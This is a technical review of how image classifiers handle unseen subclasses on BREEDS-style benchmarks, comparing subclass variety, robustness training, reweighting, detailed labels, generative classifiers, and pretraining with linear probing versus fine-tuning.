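The number of training subclasses probably affects target accuracy more than the choice between good convolutional networks does. The best evidence is an experiment by Su and colleagues, who trained a ResNet-50 on IN-25 with one to four subclasses per superclass. They used the same number of images each time to separate the effect of subclass variety from that of the amount of data.

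| Training subclasses per superclass | Source accuracy (%) | Target accuracy (%) | Accuracy gap (points) | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.8 | 26.1 | 53.7 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 85.2 | 35.9 | 49.3 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 85.6 | 44.4 | 41.2 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 85.8 | 45.8 | 40.0 | 0.53 |

Target accuracy is 19.7 points higher with four subclasses than with one. From two subclasses to four, target accuracy rises by 9.9 points while source accuracy changes by only 0.6. A general improvement in the classifier would have raised both. For a developer who can label only a fixed number of photographs, this is a strong argument for including more kinds of dog and fewer photographs of each.

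There are two plausible reasons why variety helps. First, it can make shortcuts useless. If the only training dogs are Dalmatians, a network can recognise "dog" by black spots on a white coat, but adding poodles and terriers forces it to learn features that all three breeds share. Second, each new breed makes it more likely that some training breed resembles the next unfamiliar dog, in which case the network can classify that dog correctly without having learned what dogs in general look like. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but a researcher could test them by adding subclasses that are all equally different from the held-out ones.

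Adding a fourth subclass gains only 1.4 points, compared with 8.5 for the third. This may reflect diminishing returns, but the choice of subclasses could also be responsible, since one unusual addition may help more than another. Five of the 25 superclasses in IN-25 also have fewer than four training subclasses, so unless Su and colleagues left those five out, the last step could add variety to only 20 superclasses.

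All four networks are much weaker than the ResNet-50 trained on the full IN-25 training set, which reaches 60.7% target accuracy. A single subclass can fill a budget of at most 1,300 images, the most training images any ImageNet class has. The four networks therefore had at most 32,500 images each, about a fifteenth of the full set. Variety does not make up for too little data, and the full set has many more images and much more variety.

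### Differences between superclasses

Accuracy averages 60.7% but varies very widely between superclasses. Su and colleagues report results for each superclass in IN-25, using the ResNet-50 trained on all the source images. The table groups the superclasses by their number of training subclasses and gives each group's average accuracy.

| Training subclasses | Number of superclasses | Source accuracy (%) | Target accuracy (%) |
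|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 5 | 87.4 | 23.5 |
| 4 to 15 | 15 | 90.0 | 63.6 |
| 27 to 117 | 5 | 95.7 | 88.9 |

Source accuracy differs by only 8 points between the top and bottom groups, while target accuracy differs by 65. The extremes are "dog", which has 117 training subclasses, and "big cat", which has three. Accuracy falls from 98.7% to 96.0% for "dog" and from 96.0% to 5.3% for "big cat". The network got about 16 of the 300 test images of new big cats right, compared with about 12 expected from random guessing among 25 superclasses.

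The number of subclasses doesn't fully explain target accuracy. "Utensil" and "cat" have five each, but target accuracy is 34.7% for utensils and 67.0% for cats. "Amphibian" reaches 82.0% with eight, while "vegetable" reaches only 49.7% with eleven. Frogs of different species share a body plan, whereas a new vegetable may look nothing like the ones in the training set.

The contrast between dogs and big cats also overstates the effect of variety, for several reasons:

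- Dogs have far more images. They make up 117 of the 383 training subclasses, or 31%, and big cats less than 1%.
- A network trained on so many dogs is likely to answer "dog" when it is unsure. This raises its accuracy on dogs, and the resulting mistakes count against other superclasses.
- Some of the "new" dogs may be familiar breeds under a broader label such as "hound".

The experiment with a fixed number of images is therefore better evidence that variety matters. The results by superclass show that a network can fail badly on one category even when its average performance is respectable.

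### Big cats and the rival label "cat"

IN-25 has separate superclasses for "cat" and "big cat", both from Hendrycks and Dietterich's original list of 25. Labelling a lioness "cat" is a fairly reasonable mistake, but it is scored the same as labelling her "footwear". Su and colleagues don't report which wrong labels the network chose or name the three big cats in the training set.

The counts that Su and colleagues give suggest what the missing names are. The 1,000-class version of ImageNet has six big cats (lion, tiger, leopard, snow leopard, jaguar and cheetah) and four bears, though Su and colleagues count only two bears. Their counts for both big cats and bears fit a rule that keeps only classes with no narrower class below them in WordNet. This rule would remove lion, tiger and leopard because WordNet lists lioness, Bengal tiger and leopardess under them. It also gives 117 dogs, since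 the only dog it removes is the Dalmatian, which has "liver-spotted dalmatian" below it.

If this reconstruction is right, the training set for "big cat" consists of snow leopards, jaguars and cheetahs, all of which have spots. The network could reach 96% on the source domain by learning that a spotted cat is a big cat. It would then have to recognise lionesses and tigresses without having seen a lion or tiger under that label.

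The rule also leaves five subclasses for "cat" (tabby, tiger cat, Persian cat, Egyptian cat and cougar), which is the number that Su and colleagues give. Cougars, with their plain tawny coats, look a lot like lionesses. The "tiger cat" subclass is a bigger problem because it includes mislabelled tigers, which Galileo, a company that sells tools for finding faulty data, also noticed. By Kisel and colleagues' estimate, about 300 tiger photographs would be labelled "cat" in the training data, and hardly any would be labelled "big cat". A network trained on these photographs would therefore be following its training labels if it classified a tiger as "cat".

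The rival label therefore probably explains part of the collapse, but it can't explain all of it. "Bear" has two training subclasses and no near-duplicate among the other superclasses, yet its accuracy falls from 88.3% to 19.3%. By the same reconstruction, the training bears are polar bears and sloth bears, and the test includes grizzlies. Having few training subclasses is enough to cause a severe failure, and the "cat" label may have made the collapse nearly complete.

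Anyone with the network's saved predictions could check this by counting how many of the 300 big cats it labelled "cat". The count would matter a great deal for the "big cat" score but little for the benchmark as a whole. Even if every error on big cats were a "cat" answer and the benchmark accepted them all, average target accuracy would rise by only 3.8 points, to 64.5%, and the accuracy gap would still be more than 26 points.

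## Training methods meant to improve robustness

Standard training lets a network use any feature that separates the classes in the training images, whether or not new subclasses share it. In Living-17, both dog breeds used in training, the bloodhound and the Pekinese, have hanging ears. A network that identified dogs by such ears would do well on these two breeds but fail on the papillon, a held-out breed whose ears usually stand upright. To discourage such shortcuts, researchers have altered the training images, given some images more weight, supplied more detailed labels, and replaced the usual classifier with one that models what each class looks like. All of these methods can be used without images of the held-out subclasses. On the BREEDS tasks, most have helped little or not at all.

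### Altering the training images

Santurkar and colleagues tested four ways of altering training images. These were designed mostly to protect networks against noise and other artificial changes, but each also makes some features less useful during training, which could lead a network to rely on features that more subclasses share.

- Adversarial training. For each image x with label y, the training program searches for a small change δ that makes the network's error as large as possible, then trains the network on the changed image. The aim is to minimise the average of max loss(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with length at most ε. Santurkar and colleagues used ε = 0.5 and ε = 1, with three search steps per image. This discourages the use of faint patterns that a tiny change could wipe out.
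- Random erasing. With a probability of one half, the program covers a block that takes up between 2% and 33% of the image. The network can't rely on a single part, such as the ears, because that part is sometimes missing.
- Gaussian noise. The program adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, which hides fine detail.
- Stylized images. These have altered textures, so the network relies more on shape.

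Santurkar and colleagues conclude that these methods have a small but non-trivial effect, improving relative accuracy by a few percentage points at most. They also conclude that adversarial training and random erasing often help a model keep more of its source accuracy, but their published accuracies support an even weaker conclusion for adversarial training. The table shows these accuracies for ResNet-50, where ε = 0 is standard training.

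| Task | Target accuracy (%), ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | Relative accuracy, ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 62.5 | 63.0 | 61.2 | 0.683 | 0.701 | 0.682 |
| Entity-30 | 51.2 | 50.7 | 51.0 | 0.573 | 0.580 | 0.589 |
| Living-17 | 58.2 | 56.0 | 54.6 | 0.630 | 0.616 | 0.610 |
| Non-living-26 | 41.8 | 42.6 | 41.7 | 0.475 | 0.483 | 0.484 |

At ε = 0.5, adversarial training raises relative accuracy by 0.019 on Entity-13 and lowers it by 0.014 on Living-17. If the errors in the two models' scores are independent, the published 95% confidence intervals imply margins of error of about 0.020 for the Entity-13 difference and 0.040 for the Living-17 difference, so neither is clearly distinguishable from zero. The true margins may be narrower because the models classified the same test images, but these estimates leave out variation between training runs.

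The ResNet-18 results are no stronger evidence that adversarial training helps. Across both networks and both values of ε, relative accuracy was higher than with standard training in eight of 16 comparisons, once by only 0.0001, and target accuracy was higher in two. On Living-17, relative accuracy fell in all four comparisons, by 0.014 to 0.024, so adversarial training may do slight harm there.

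Choosing a different network did more for target accuracy than adversarial training. A ResNet-34 with standard training beat both adversarially trained ResNet-50 models on all four tasks. It also needed much less compute, since the three search steps per image in adversarial training roughly quadruple the training compute. Adversarial training looked better after the researchers retrained the last layer on labelled target images, but this retraining exposed the models to the held-out subclasses.

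Santurkar and colleagues tested the other three methods on ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. The table gives target accuracy for ResNet-18 in percent, with relative accuracy in brackets.

| Training method | Entity-13 | Entity-30 | Living-17 | Non-living-26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.5 (0.677) | 50.0 (0.569) | 58.2 (0.633) | 41.9 (0.475) |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.5 | 61.1 (0.685) | 48.9 (0.571) | 55.8 (0.617) | 41.0 (0.475) |
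| Random erasing | 62.8 (0.690) | 50.0 (0.567) | 59.6 (0.640) | 43.2 (0.487) |
| Gaussian noise | 47.9 (0.622) | 35.8 (0.483) | 46.2 (0.576) | 35.1 (0.450) |
| Stylized images | 50.2 (0.653) | 37.7 (0.531) | 44.0 (0.555) | 30.6 (0.428) |

Random erasing has the best record, raising target accuracy in six of eight comparisons across the two networks, by 0.6 points on average and 1.4 at most. Each of these changes is within the margin of error, and ResNet-34 did slightly worse with erasing on both Entity tasks. Still, the method adds little computation and did not noticeably lower source accuracy, so there are few reasons not to use it.

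Training with Gaussian noise lowered target accuracy by 7 to 14 points, possibly because there was too much noise. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 has a length of about 0.2 × √150,528 ≈ 78. If the pixel scale was the same, this is at least 78 times as large as the changes in adversarial training. However, random noise does far less damage than a deliberately chosen change of the same length. Santurkar and colleagues did not tune the methods thoroughly, and they expect a better noise level would bring the results close to those of adversarial training.

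Training on stylized images lowered target accuracy by 11 to 16 points. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that texture may be an important feature for these tasks, especially under subpopulation shift. This is plausible, since fur and feathers help identify animals. But source accuracy also fell by 12 to 18 points, so the networks did worse on ordinary photographs even when the subclasses were familiar. Training on a mix of original and stylized images would be a fairer test of whether relying on shape helps with new subclasses.

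### Giving some images more weight

Other methods change how much weight each image gets in training, without altering the images. Yang and colleagues compared 20 training algorithms on 12 datasets, including Living-17. For each algorithm and dataset, they tried 16 random settings and kept the one with the best worst-class accuracy on validation images. They then trained three networks with that setting, each from a different random seed. Every algorithm, including standard training, therefore got the same number of tuning attempts.

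The ResNet-50s for Living-17 started from random weights, but the networks for the other image datasets were pretrained. Three of the 20 algorithms need group labels during training, so the Living-17 results cover the remaining 17. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of target accuracy over the three runs, and the accuracy on the worst superclass.

| Algorithm | What it changes | Target accuracy (%) | Worst superclass (%) |
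|---|---|---|---|
| ReWeightCRT | Retrains the last layer with class weights | 33.1 ± 0.1 | 9.3 |
| ReSample | Draws equally from each class | 31.4 ± 0.6 | 6.7 |
| GroupDRO | Gives more weight to groups with larger errors | 31.1 ± 1.0 | 6.0 |
| CRT | Retrains the last layer on class-balanced samples | 31.1 ± 0.1 | 6.3 |
| Mixup, LISA | Train on blends of images and their labels | 29.8 ± 1.8 | 8.7 |
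| BSoftmax | Corrects predictions for class frequency | 28.6 ± 1.4 | 6.7 |
| JTT | Trains a second model with more weight on the first one's errors | 28.3 ± 1.1 | 5.7 |
| Standard training | Nothing | 27.7 ± 1.1 | 5.7 |
| ReWeight, SqrtReWeight, CBLoss | Weight images by class size | 27.7 ± 1.1 | 5.7 |
| CVaRDRO | Gives more weight to the images with the largest errors | 27.3 ± 1.6 | 4.0 |
| Focal | Gives less weight to images the model already classifies well | 26.9 ± 0.6 | 5.3 |
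| LfF | Uses a deliberately biased model to reweight images for a second one | 26.4 ± 1.3 | 7.0 |
| DFR | Retrains the last layer on balanced data | 26.3 ± 0.4 | 6.0 |
| LDAM | Requires a larger safety margin for rare classes | 24.3 ± 0.8 | 4.0 |

The 27.7% figure for standard training is the average accuracy over all 17 superclasses, as Yang and colleagues' detailed results show. It is easy to mistake for worst-class accuracy because their summary table lists it alongside worst-group results for other datasets. Accuracy on the worst superclass was 5.7%, about the same as random guessing.

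ReWeight, SqrtReWeight and CBLoss match standard training exactly because the 17 superclasses each have 2,340 training images. Methods of this kind minimise a weighted sum:

L = Σ w_g L_g

Here L_g is the average error on group g and w_g is its weight. When the weights depend on class size and all classes are the same size, the weights are equal and the sum is the ordinary loss multiplied by a constant.

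Weighting by subclass would not solve the problem either, since a held-out breed such as the papillon has no training images to weight. GroupDRO has the same difficulty because it raises a group's weight after measuring a large error on that group. Such methods can still shift weight between breeds in the training set, for example from bloodhounds to Pekinese, which might encourage the network to learn what the two breeds share. But Yang and colleagues' algorithms did not have subclass labels, so the group-based ones treated each superclass as one group.

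Because the classes are equal in size, balancing does not easily explain ReWeightCRT's lead of 5.4 points over standard training. ReSample draws equally from each class, which is almost the same as standard training here, yet it scored 3.7 points higher. Differences of this size may come from the random search for settings. CRT and ReWeightCRT also give the last layer extra training, which could help a network that isn't fully trained.

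The models may not have been fully trained. All 17 algorithms scored far below Santurkar and colleagues' ResNet-50, which reached 58.2% on Living-17 with standard training. This gap of about 30 points is more than three times the gap between the best and worst algorithms in the table.

The learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, is a likely cause. Yang and colleagues searched rates between 0.0001 and 0.01, a range better suited to pretrained networks, while Santurkar and colleagues used 0.1. Su and colleagues also used 0.1, and their ResNet-50 reached 56.8% after processing a similar number of images. A method that helps a poorly trained network may not help a well-trained one, so the ranking in the table is weak guidance for anyone building a classifier.

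The overall lack of progress doesn't depend only on these weak networks. Yang and colleagues used pretrained networks on two other datasets where the test data contains attributes missing from training, and the gains were small there too:

- On ImageNetBG, which places objects on unfamiliar backgrounds, the best algorithm scored 78.2% and standard training 76.8%.
- On NICO++, the best algorithm had a worst-group accuracy of 38.0% and standard training had 35.0%, with standard deviations of about 4 points.

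Deep feature reweighting (DFR) raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 69.1% to 89.0%. The Waterbirds training data contains every combination of bird and background, so the network has examples of waterbirds over land to learn from.

Yang and colleagues also rebalanced the last layer and the rest of the network separately. Rebalancing the last layer improved results by an average of 8.1 for spurious correlations and 11.9 for class imbalance. For missing attributes, both kinds of rebalancing made results worse by 0.4. Santurkar and colleagues got large gains when they retrained the last layer, but they used images of the held-out subclasses, and the gains probably came from those new images rather than from the retraining itself.

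When to stop training mattered about as much as the choice of algorithm. On Living-17, stopping at the highest overall validation accuracy gave results 4.5 points below the best possible stopping point on average. Stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy reduced that gap to 1.6 points. The results varied a lot between models, but stopping by worst-class accuracy requires no subclass labels and no change to the training itself.

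### More detailed labels

A network trained only on superclass labels doesn't need to distinguish a bloodhound from a Pekinese. More detailed labels might force it to learn more about each image, including features that help it classify a new breed. Labels for broader categories could also help, by indicating which superclasses are related.

Hierarchical supervision uses several levels of labels. *Encoding Hierarchical Information in Neural Networks helps in Subpopulation Shift* (Mukherjee, Garg and Roy, 2021) argues that standard networks struggle with new subclasses because they treat every class as independent. Its method conditions training on the hierarchy, so the network learns a class in relation to the broader category above it. The paper reports improvements of up to 3% in accuracy and up to 11% in "graphical distance", which measures how far apart the predicted and correct classes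 are in the hierarchy.

The result for distance may be useful even where accuracy barely changes. Calling an unfamiliar fox a wolf is a milder mistake than calling it a crab, and a classifier whose mistakes are more often mild is safer in some applications. But both figures are best cases, and on a test the size of Living-17, with 1,700 target images, the margin of error for the difference between two models is about 3 points.

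Su and colleagues tested subclass labels more directly. They trained a network from random weights to predict the training subclasses, then froze its features and trained a new last layer to predict superclasses. They compared this network with one trained on superclass labels from the start. The table shows the accuracy gap, in percentage points, for each procedure.

| Network | Living-17: superclass labels only | Living-17: subclass labels first | Non-living-26: superclass labels only | Non-living-26: subclass labels first |
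|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 33.0 | 33.8 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 28.7 | 29.7 | 37.6 | 38.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 32.4 | 31.6 | 38.6 | 38.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 37.2 | 34.9 | 32.9 | 30.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 32.1 | 32.9 | 38.0 | 36.2 |

Across twelve cases, including two networks trained on CIFAR-100, the gap shrank in six, grew in five and stayed the same in one, for an average reduction of 0.3 points. Su and colleagues describe the two procedures as equal in accuracy, so there was no general improvement that the gaps fail to show. The vision transformer is the only network whose gap shrank by more than 2 points on both BREEDS tasks. More detailed labels may help a network that has too little data, but each result comes from a single run.

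This is a fairly weak test of detailed labels in general. Living-17 and Non-living-26 have only two training subclasses per superclass, so a subclass label adds one bit of information to each image. iNat-25 averages 137 training species per order, so species labels would add about seven bits, but Su and colleagues did not run the comparison on it.

Even so, the result complements their experiment on variety, in which adding training subclasses raised target accuracy a great deal. Naming the subclasses already in the training data hardly changed the gap. A limited budget is therefore probably better spent on photographs of more breeds than on breed labels.

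ANCOR is a method for coarse-to-fine recognition, which sounds similar to robustness to subpopulation shift but has a different goal. The network trains on superclass labels and must later tell the subclasses apart, given a few labelled examples of each. ANCOR adds a training objective that keeps different images of the same superclass distinguishable. If it works, the network's features can separate Dalmatians from poodles. This doesn't show that the network would label a Dalmatian as a dog if the breed were missing from its training data, and features that emphasise differences between breeds could conceivably make that harder.

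### Generative classifiers

The classifiers described so far are discriminative, meaning that they estimate p(y | x), the probability of a label y given an image x. A generative classifier instead estimates p(x | y), the probability of the image given the label, and applies Bayes' theorem. It chooses the label with the largest value of:

p(x | y) × p(y)

When the classes are equally common, p(y) is the same for all of them, so the classifier picks the class under which the image is most probable.

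*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) puts this into practice with diffusion models, the type of network behind many image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and here it also receives the class label. Classifying an image takes four steps:

1. Compress the image into a smaller array of numbers x, and add random noise ε to get x_t = √ᾱ_t x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε. The value of ᾱ_t determines how much of the image remains.
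2. Run the network on x_t once for each possible label y, to obtain a prediction of the noise.
3. Calculate the squared error of each prediction, ‖ε_θ(x_t, y) − ε‖².
4. Repeat with many noise samples, and choose the label with the lowest average error.

The method works because a network trained to remove noise from dog pictures labeled "dog" should predict the noise in a dog picture better when given that label than when given "crab".

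Generative classifiers may be more robust than discriminative ones because they have to learn more features. A discriminative network can stop improving once a few features separate the training classes. If hanging ears are enough to identify the training dogs, its errors become small and further training teaches it little about muzzles or paws. A generative network has to model the whole image, so it must learn those features too. An image of an unfamiliar breed, such as a papillon, may be improbable under "dog", but the generative classifier still labels it correctly if it is even less probable under every other label.

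Experiments on other datasets support parts of this argument. On a dataset of online comments, the training signal from typical examples faded quickly for a discriminative model but not for a generative one. Training the discriminative model to also model the text, without conditioning on the label, did not improve its worst-group accuracy, which was 35.4% with the extra task and 35.7% without it. The generative classifier reached 61.4%. The benefit therefore seems to come from modelling each class separately, not just from learning more about the input.

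A simplified example shows when the advantage should disappear. The label is +1 or −1, and each data point has three kinds of feature:

- a core feature, equal to the label plus random variation with standard deviation σ;
- a shortcut feature, which agrees with the label 90% of the time;
- 1,024 features of pure noise.

With σ = 0.15, a simple generative method put almost no weight on the shortcut after as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression, a discriminative method, kept using the shortcut until it had thousands of examples. With σ = 0.6, the generative method was less accurate than logistic regression both overall and on examples where the shortcut was misleading.

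Generative classifiers favour features that predict the label consistently. This should work well when only the background changes, such as from land to water behind a bird. It may work less well for new subclasses, such as unseen dog breeds, because the features that dogs share, such as head shape, vary a lot between breeds.

The results on BREEDS are nevertheless encouraging. On both Living-17 and Entity-30, the generative classifiers had higher target accuracy than discriminative networks with the same source accuracy, which means positive effective robustness. The effect was much stronger on Entity-30. None of the other source-only methods has comparably good evidence on these tasks, but the results appear only as a plot, without exact accuracies, and several features of the comparison call for caution:

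- The discriminative results come from Santurkar and colleagues' 2020 experiments, so the two kinds of classifier did not share a training setup.
- In the main experiments, each point for a generative classifier is a stage of one training run, while each discriminative point is a separate run. If the BREEDS plot follows the same practice, it compares partly trained generative models with fully trained discriminative ones.
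- The diffusion models started from random weights, but in the main experiments the encoder that compresses the images was pretrained. It may have processed images of the held-out subclasses.

To test how much the encoder mattered, the researchers replaced it on three other datasets with a simple one fitted only to the training images. Accuracy rose from 90.8% to 93.8% on tissue slides from a new hospital, but worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%. The best discriminative method in the study reached only 32.9% on Waterbirds, so the pretrained encoder can't account for the whole advantage there. The same test on Living-17 and Entity-30 would show whether the gains on new subclasses also persist without the pretrained encoder.

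Model size is another possible explanation, since the diffusion model has 395 million parameters and a ResNet-50 has 26 million. But larger discriminative networks did not do consistently better on the datasets where the researchers tried them, which makes this explanation less likely.

The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation the classifier needs. The researchers drew 100 noise samples per class for the two-class datasets. At that rate, classifying one Living-17 photograph would take 1,700 passes through the diffusion model, compared with a single pass through a much smaller ResNet-50.

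## Pretrained models and the problem of classes already seen

Most developers start with a network already trained on a larger collection of images and adapt it to their own classes, rather than training an image classifier from random weights. On the BREEDS tasks, starting from a pretrained network helps far more than random erasing or adversarial training did. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) reached a target accuracy of 82.2% on Living-17 with a pretrained ResNet-50, compared with 58.2% for the one that Santurkar and colleagues trained from scratch.

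The 82.2% is hard to interpret because the pretraining images included the held-out subclasses. For example, Living-17 holds out two dog breeds, Great Pyrenees and papillons, but ImageNet's training set contains many photographs of both. A network pretrained on all of ImageNet has already learned from those photographs, so its target accuracy does not measure how well it handles a new kind of dog.

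Developers adapt a pretrained network mainly by linear probing or fine-tuning. Both methods treat the network as a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a head, the last layer, which turns those numbers into a score for each class. Linear probing freezes the feature extractor and trains only a new head. Fine-tuning trains all the layers, usually starting from the pretrained feature extractor and a randomly initialized head.

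### What stays unseen after pretraining

How much of the original test survives depends on the pretraining data:

- Labelled ImageNet. The network learns to name all 1,000 classes, including every subclass that the BREEDS tasks hold out. It therefore already has features that separate papillons from the other 999 classes. The test photographs are still new, since they come from the validation set, and no label has told the network that papillons and bloodhounds are both dogs.
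- Unlabelled ImageNet. Contrastive learning makes several altered versions of each photograph, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. It trains the network to give similar features to versions of the same photograph and dissimilar features to different photographs. Papillons still count as an unseen subclass, but their appearance is no longer new.
- Images and text from the web. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match images with their captions. A caption that mentions "our papillon, a very good dog" supplies the appearance, the breed and the superclass all at once. OpenAI has not published the training set, so outsiders can't list the subclasses that are missing from it.

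IN-25 is less exposed to the first two kinds, because its unseen subclasses lie outside the 1,000 standard classes. It still has overlaps such as "hound", and a network pretrained on the full ImageNet collection or on web data may have trained on any of its subclasses.

### How much the held-out images contribute

An experiment in *Connect, Not Collapse* comes close to measuring this contamination directly. The researchers pretrained ResNet-50s with SwAV, a contrastive method, on different sets of unlabelled images, then trained each network on labelled source images only. The table shows target accuracy in percent. The first row is standard training from random weights with the same image alterations.

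| Unlabelled images used for pretraining | Living-17 | Entity-30 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 52.5 |
| Source domain | 62.7 | 52.3 |
| Target domain | 70.4 | 60.3 |
| Both domains | 75.1 | 62.0 |
| Both domains and additional images | 82.0 | 65.9 |

Pretraining on the source domain alone brought no improvement. Replacing those images with about the same number from the target domain, using the same pretraining method, added 7.7 points on Living-17 and 8.0 on Entity-30. The gain must therefore come from the content of the images, and the obvious difference is that the target-domain images show the held-out subclasses. Pretraining on them is a form of adaptation to the target domain.

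The additional images in the last row raised accuracy on Living-17 by another 7 points, even though the network in the row above had already trained on photographs of every held-out subclass. A network pretrained on all of ImageNet with Barlow Twins, a related method, reached 85.1% on Living-17 and 64.5% on Entity-30.

In a 2026 control experiment, Su and colleagues froze a ResNet-50 pretrained on the 1,000 labelled ImageNet classes and trained a new head on IN-25. The accuracy gap was 28.0 points, compared with 30.3 for their network trained from scratch. On Living-17, Kumar and colleagues' linear probe had a gap of 14.3 points, compared with 34.2 for training from scratch. Pretraining on ImageNet thus removed more than half of the gap on Living-17, whose held-out subclasses were in the pretraining data, but less than a tenth on IN-25, whose unseen subclasses were mostly absent from it.

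The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different tasks and different kinds of pretraining. For the pretrained network, Su and colleagues published only the gaps between source and target accuracy, so their results would not show an improvement if pretraining raised both equally. They also froze the pretrained network but not the other, though freezing made little difference in their experiments with subclass labels.

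Even the IN-25 control may be contaminated. The published counts suggest that its "big cat" training data contains no lions, but the pretrained network had already learned from lions under their own ImageNet label. This would make the small improvement in the average gap more striking.

### Linear probing and fine-tuning on BREEDS

Kumar and colleagues tested which way of adapting a network works better when the test data differs from the training data. For the BREEDS tasks, they used a ResNet-50 pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet with MoCo-v2, another contrastive method. They trained it on the source domain by linear probing, by fine-tuning from a random head, and by fine-tuning from the linear probe's head. They averaged each result over three runs and chose the settings using only accuracy on source validation images.

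| Procedure | Living-17 source (%) | Living-17 target (%) | Entity-30 source (%) | Entity-30 target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch (Santurkar and colleagues) | 92.4 | 58.2 | 89.3 | 51.2 |
| Linear probing | 96.5 | 82.2 | 90.6 | 63.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 97.1 | 77.8 | 93.6 | 60.7 |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 97.8 | 82.6 | 93.7 | 62.3 |

Fine-tuning did better than linear probing on the source domain of both tasks but worse on the target domain. On Living-17, it scored 0.6 points higher than linear probing on familiar subclasses and 4.4 points lower on held-out ones. A developer who compared the two methods only on source images would have chosen fine-tuning, which did worse on new subclasses.

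Kumar and colleagues tested ten distribution shifts, most of which involved changes other than new subclasses, such as photographs in place of sketches. Linear probing had higher target accuracy than fine-tuning on eight of the ten. The two exceptions were ImageNetV2 and a similar reproduction of CIFAR-10, whose creators designed them to match the original data closely. Fine-tuning averaged 85.1% source accuracy and 59.3% target accuracy, while linear probing averaged 82.9% and 66.2%. The combined procedure did best on both, with 85.7% and 68.9%.

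The case for the combination is a bit weaker on BREEDS alone. Its target accuracy was 0.4 points above linear probing on Living-17 and 0.9 points below it on Entity-30, and both differences are within the published 90% confidence intervals. It still keeps the source accuracy of fine-tuning on these tasks, without a clear loss on new subclasses.

The advantage of linear probing also depends on the pretrained network. Kumar and colleagues repeated the Living-17 experiment with three other networks. Each cell in the table shows source accuracy followed by target accuracy, in percent.

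| Pretrained network | Linear probing | Fine-tuning | Linear probing, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v1 | 92 → 66 | 96 → 71 | not reported |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 96.5 → 82.2 | 97.1 → 77.8 | 97.8 → 82.6 |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 94.7 → 78.6 | 94.7 → 67.3 | 95.6 → 77.0 |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 97.5 → 87.6 | 97.8 → 81.5 | 98.0 → 86.1 |

Freezing pretrained features is a good idea only if they are already good. With MoCo-v1, an earlier version of MoCo-v2 with weaker features, fine-tuning scored 5 points higher than freezing on the target domain. With the CLIP ResNet-50, fine-tuning scored 11.3 points lower than freezing on new subclasses and no higher on familiar ones.

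ViT-B/16 reached only 42.5% target accuracy on Living-17 when Su and colleagues trained it from scratch, but 87.6% with CLIP pretraining and a linear probe. This supports the explanation that the transformer had failed for lack of data, but it is weak evidence of how well the model handles unseen subclasses, since CLIP's web images very probably included all of the held-out animals.

Small choices in training the head can matter as much as the choice between the two methods. Linear probing has a regularisation setting that keeps the head's weights small. When Kumar and colleagues chose this setting by target accuracy instead of source accuracy, linear probing's accuracy on Entity-30 rose from 63.2% to 69.2%, a bigger change than the 2.5-point difference between linear probing and fine-tuning. Choosing the setting this way requires labelled images of the new subclasses, but the result shows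 that the frozen features supported a much better head than the one chosen by source accuracy.

### Why fine-tuning distorts features

Kumar and colleagues explain the loss with a simplified network that has only two linear layers. The feature extractor is a matrix B, which turns an input x into features Bx, and the head is a vector v, so the output is vᵀBx. The rows of X are the training inputs and Y contains the correct outputs. Training minimises the squared error:

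L(v, B) = ‖XBᵀv − Y‖²

Fine-tuning changes B in proportion to the gradient of this error:

∇_B L = 2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX

(The main text of the paper prints this with the opposite sign and without one of the transposes. The appendix has the correct form, and the argument does not depend on the difference.)

The last factor in the gradient is X. If a direction u is orthogonal to every training input, then Xu = 0, so the gradient multiplied by u is zero and fine-tuning never changes Bu. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features only for directions that occur in the training data, which Kumar and colleagues call feature distortion. The head causes the damage, because it adjusts to the features that changed but is also applied to those that did not.

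In a two-dimensional example with invented numbers, x₁ measures how strongly an image shows hanging ears, x₂ measures how strongly it shows upright ears, and the correct score for "dog" is x₁ + x₂. Suppose pretraining has produced a perfect feature, B = (1, 1), which responds equally to both kinds of ear. All the training dogs have hanging ears, so the training input is (1, 0) and the correct output is 1.

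Linear probing changes only the head, which must satisfy v × 1 = 1, so v = 1. A papillon with upright ears, the input (0, 1), also gets a score of 1, which is correct.

Fine-tuning starts with an untrained head, say v = 0, and changes v together with the first entry of B, b₁. The second entry, b₂, stays at 1 because no training image has upright ears. With very small steps, b₁² − v² keeps its initial value of 1 throughout training. Training ends when the output is correct, at v × b₁ = 1. Only one pair of positive values satisfies both equations:

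b₁ ≈ 1.27 and v ≈ 0.79

The training dogs now get a score of 1, but the papillon gets 0.79 × 1 = 0.79. The feature has become more sensitive to hanging ears, so a smaller head weight is enough to fit the training dogs, and upright ears count for less than they should. Stopping early would not help, because v rises from 0 to 0.79 and never reaches 1.

Linear probing comes first because it avoids this problem. In this example, starting from the linear probe's head means v = 1, so the output is already correct, the gradient is zero, and the weights don't change.

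The example also shows why linear probing needs good features. If the pretrained feature were B = (1, 1.5), linear probing would give the papillon a score of 1.5, while fine-tuning would give it 1.18, which is closer to the correct value because the distortion happens to cancel part of the original error. In practice, fine-tuning can also repair poor features in ways that carry over to new subclasses, which may be why it outperformed linear probing with MoCo-v1.

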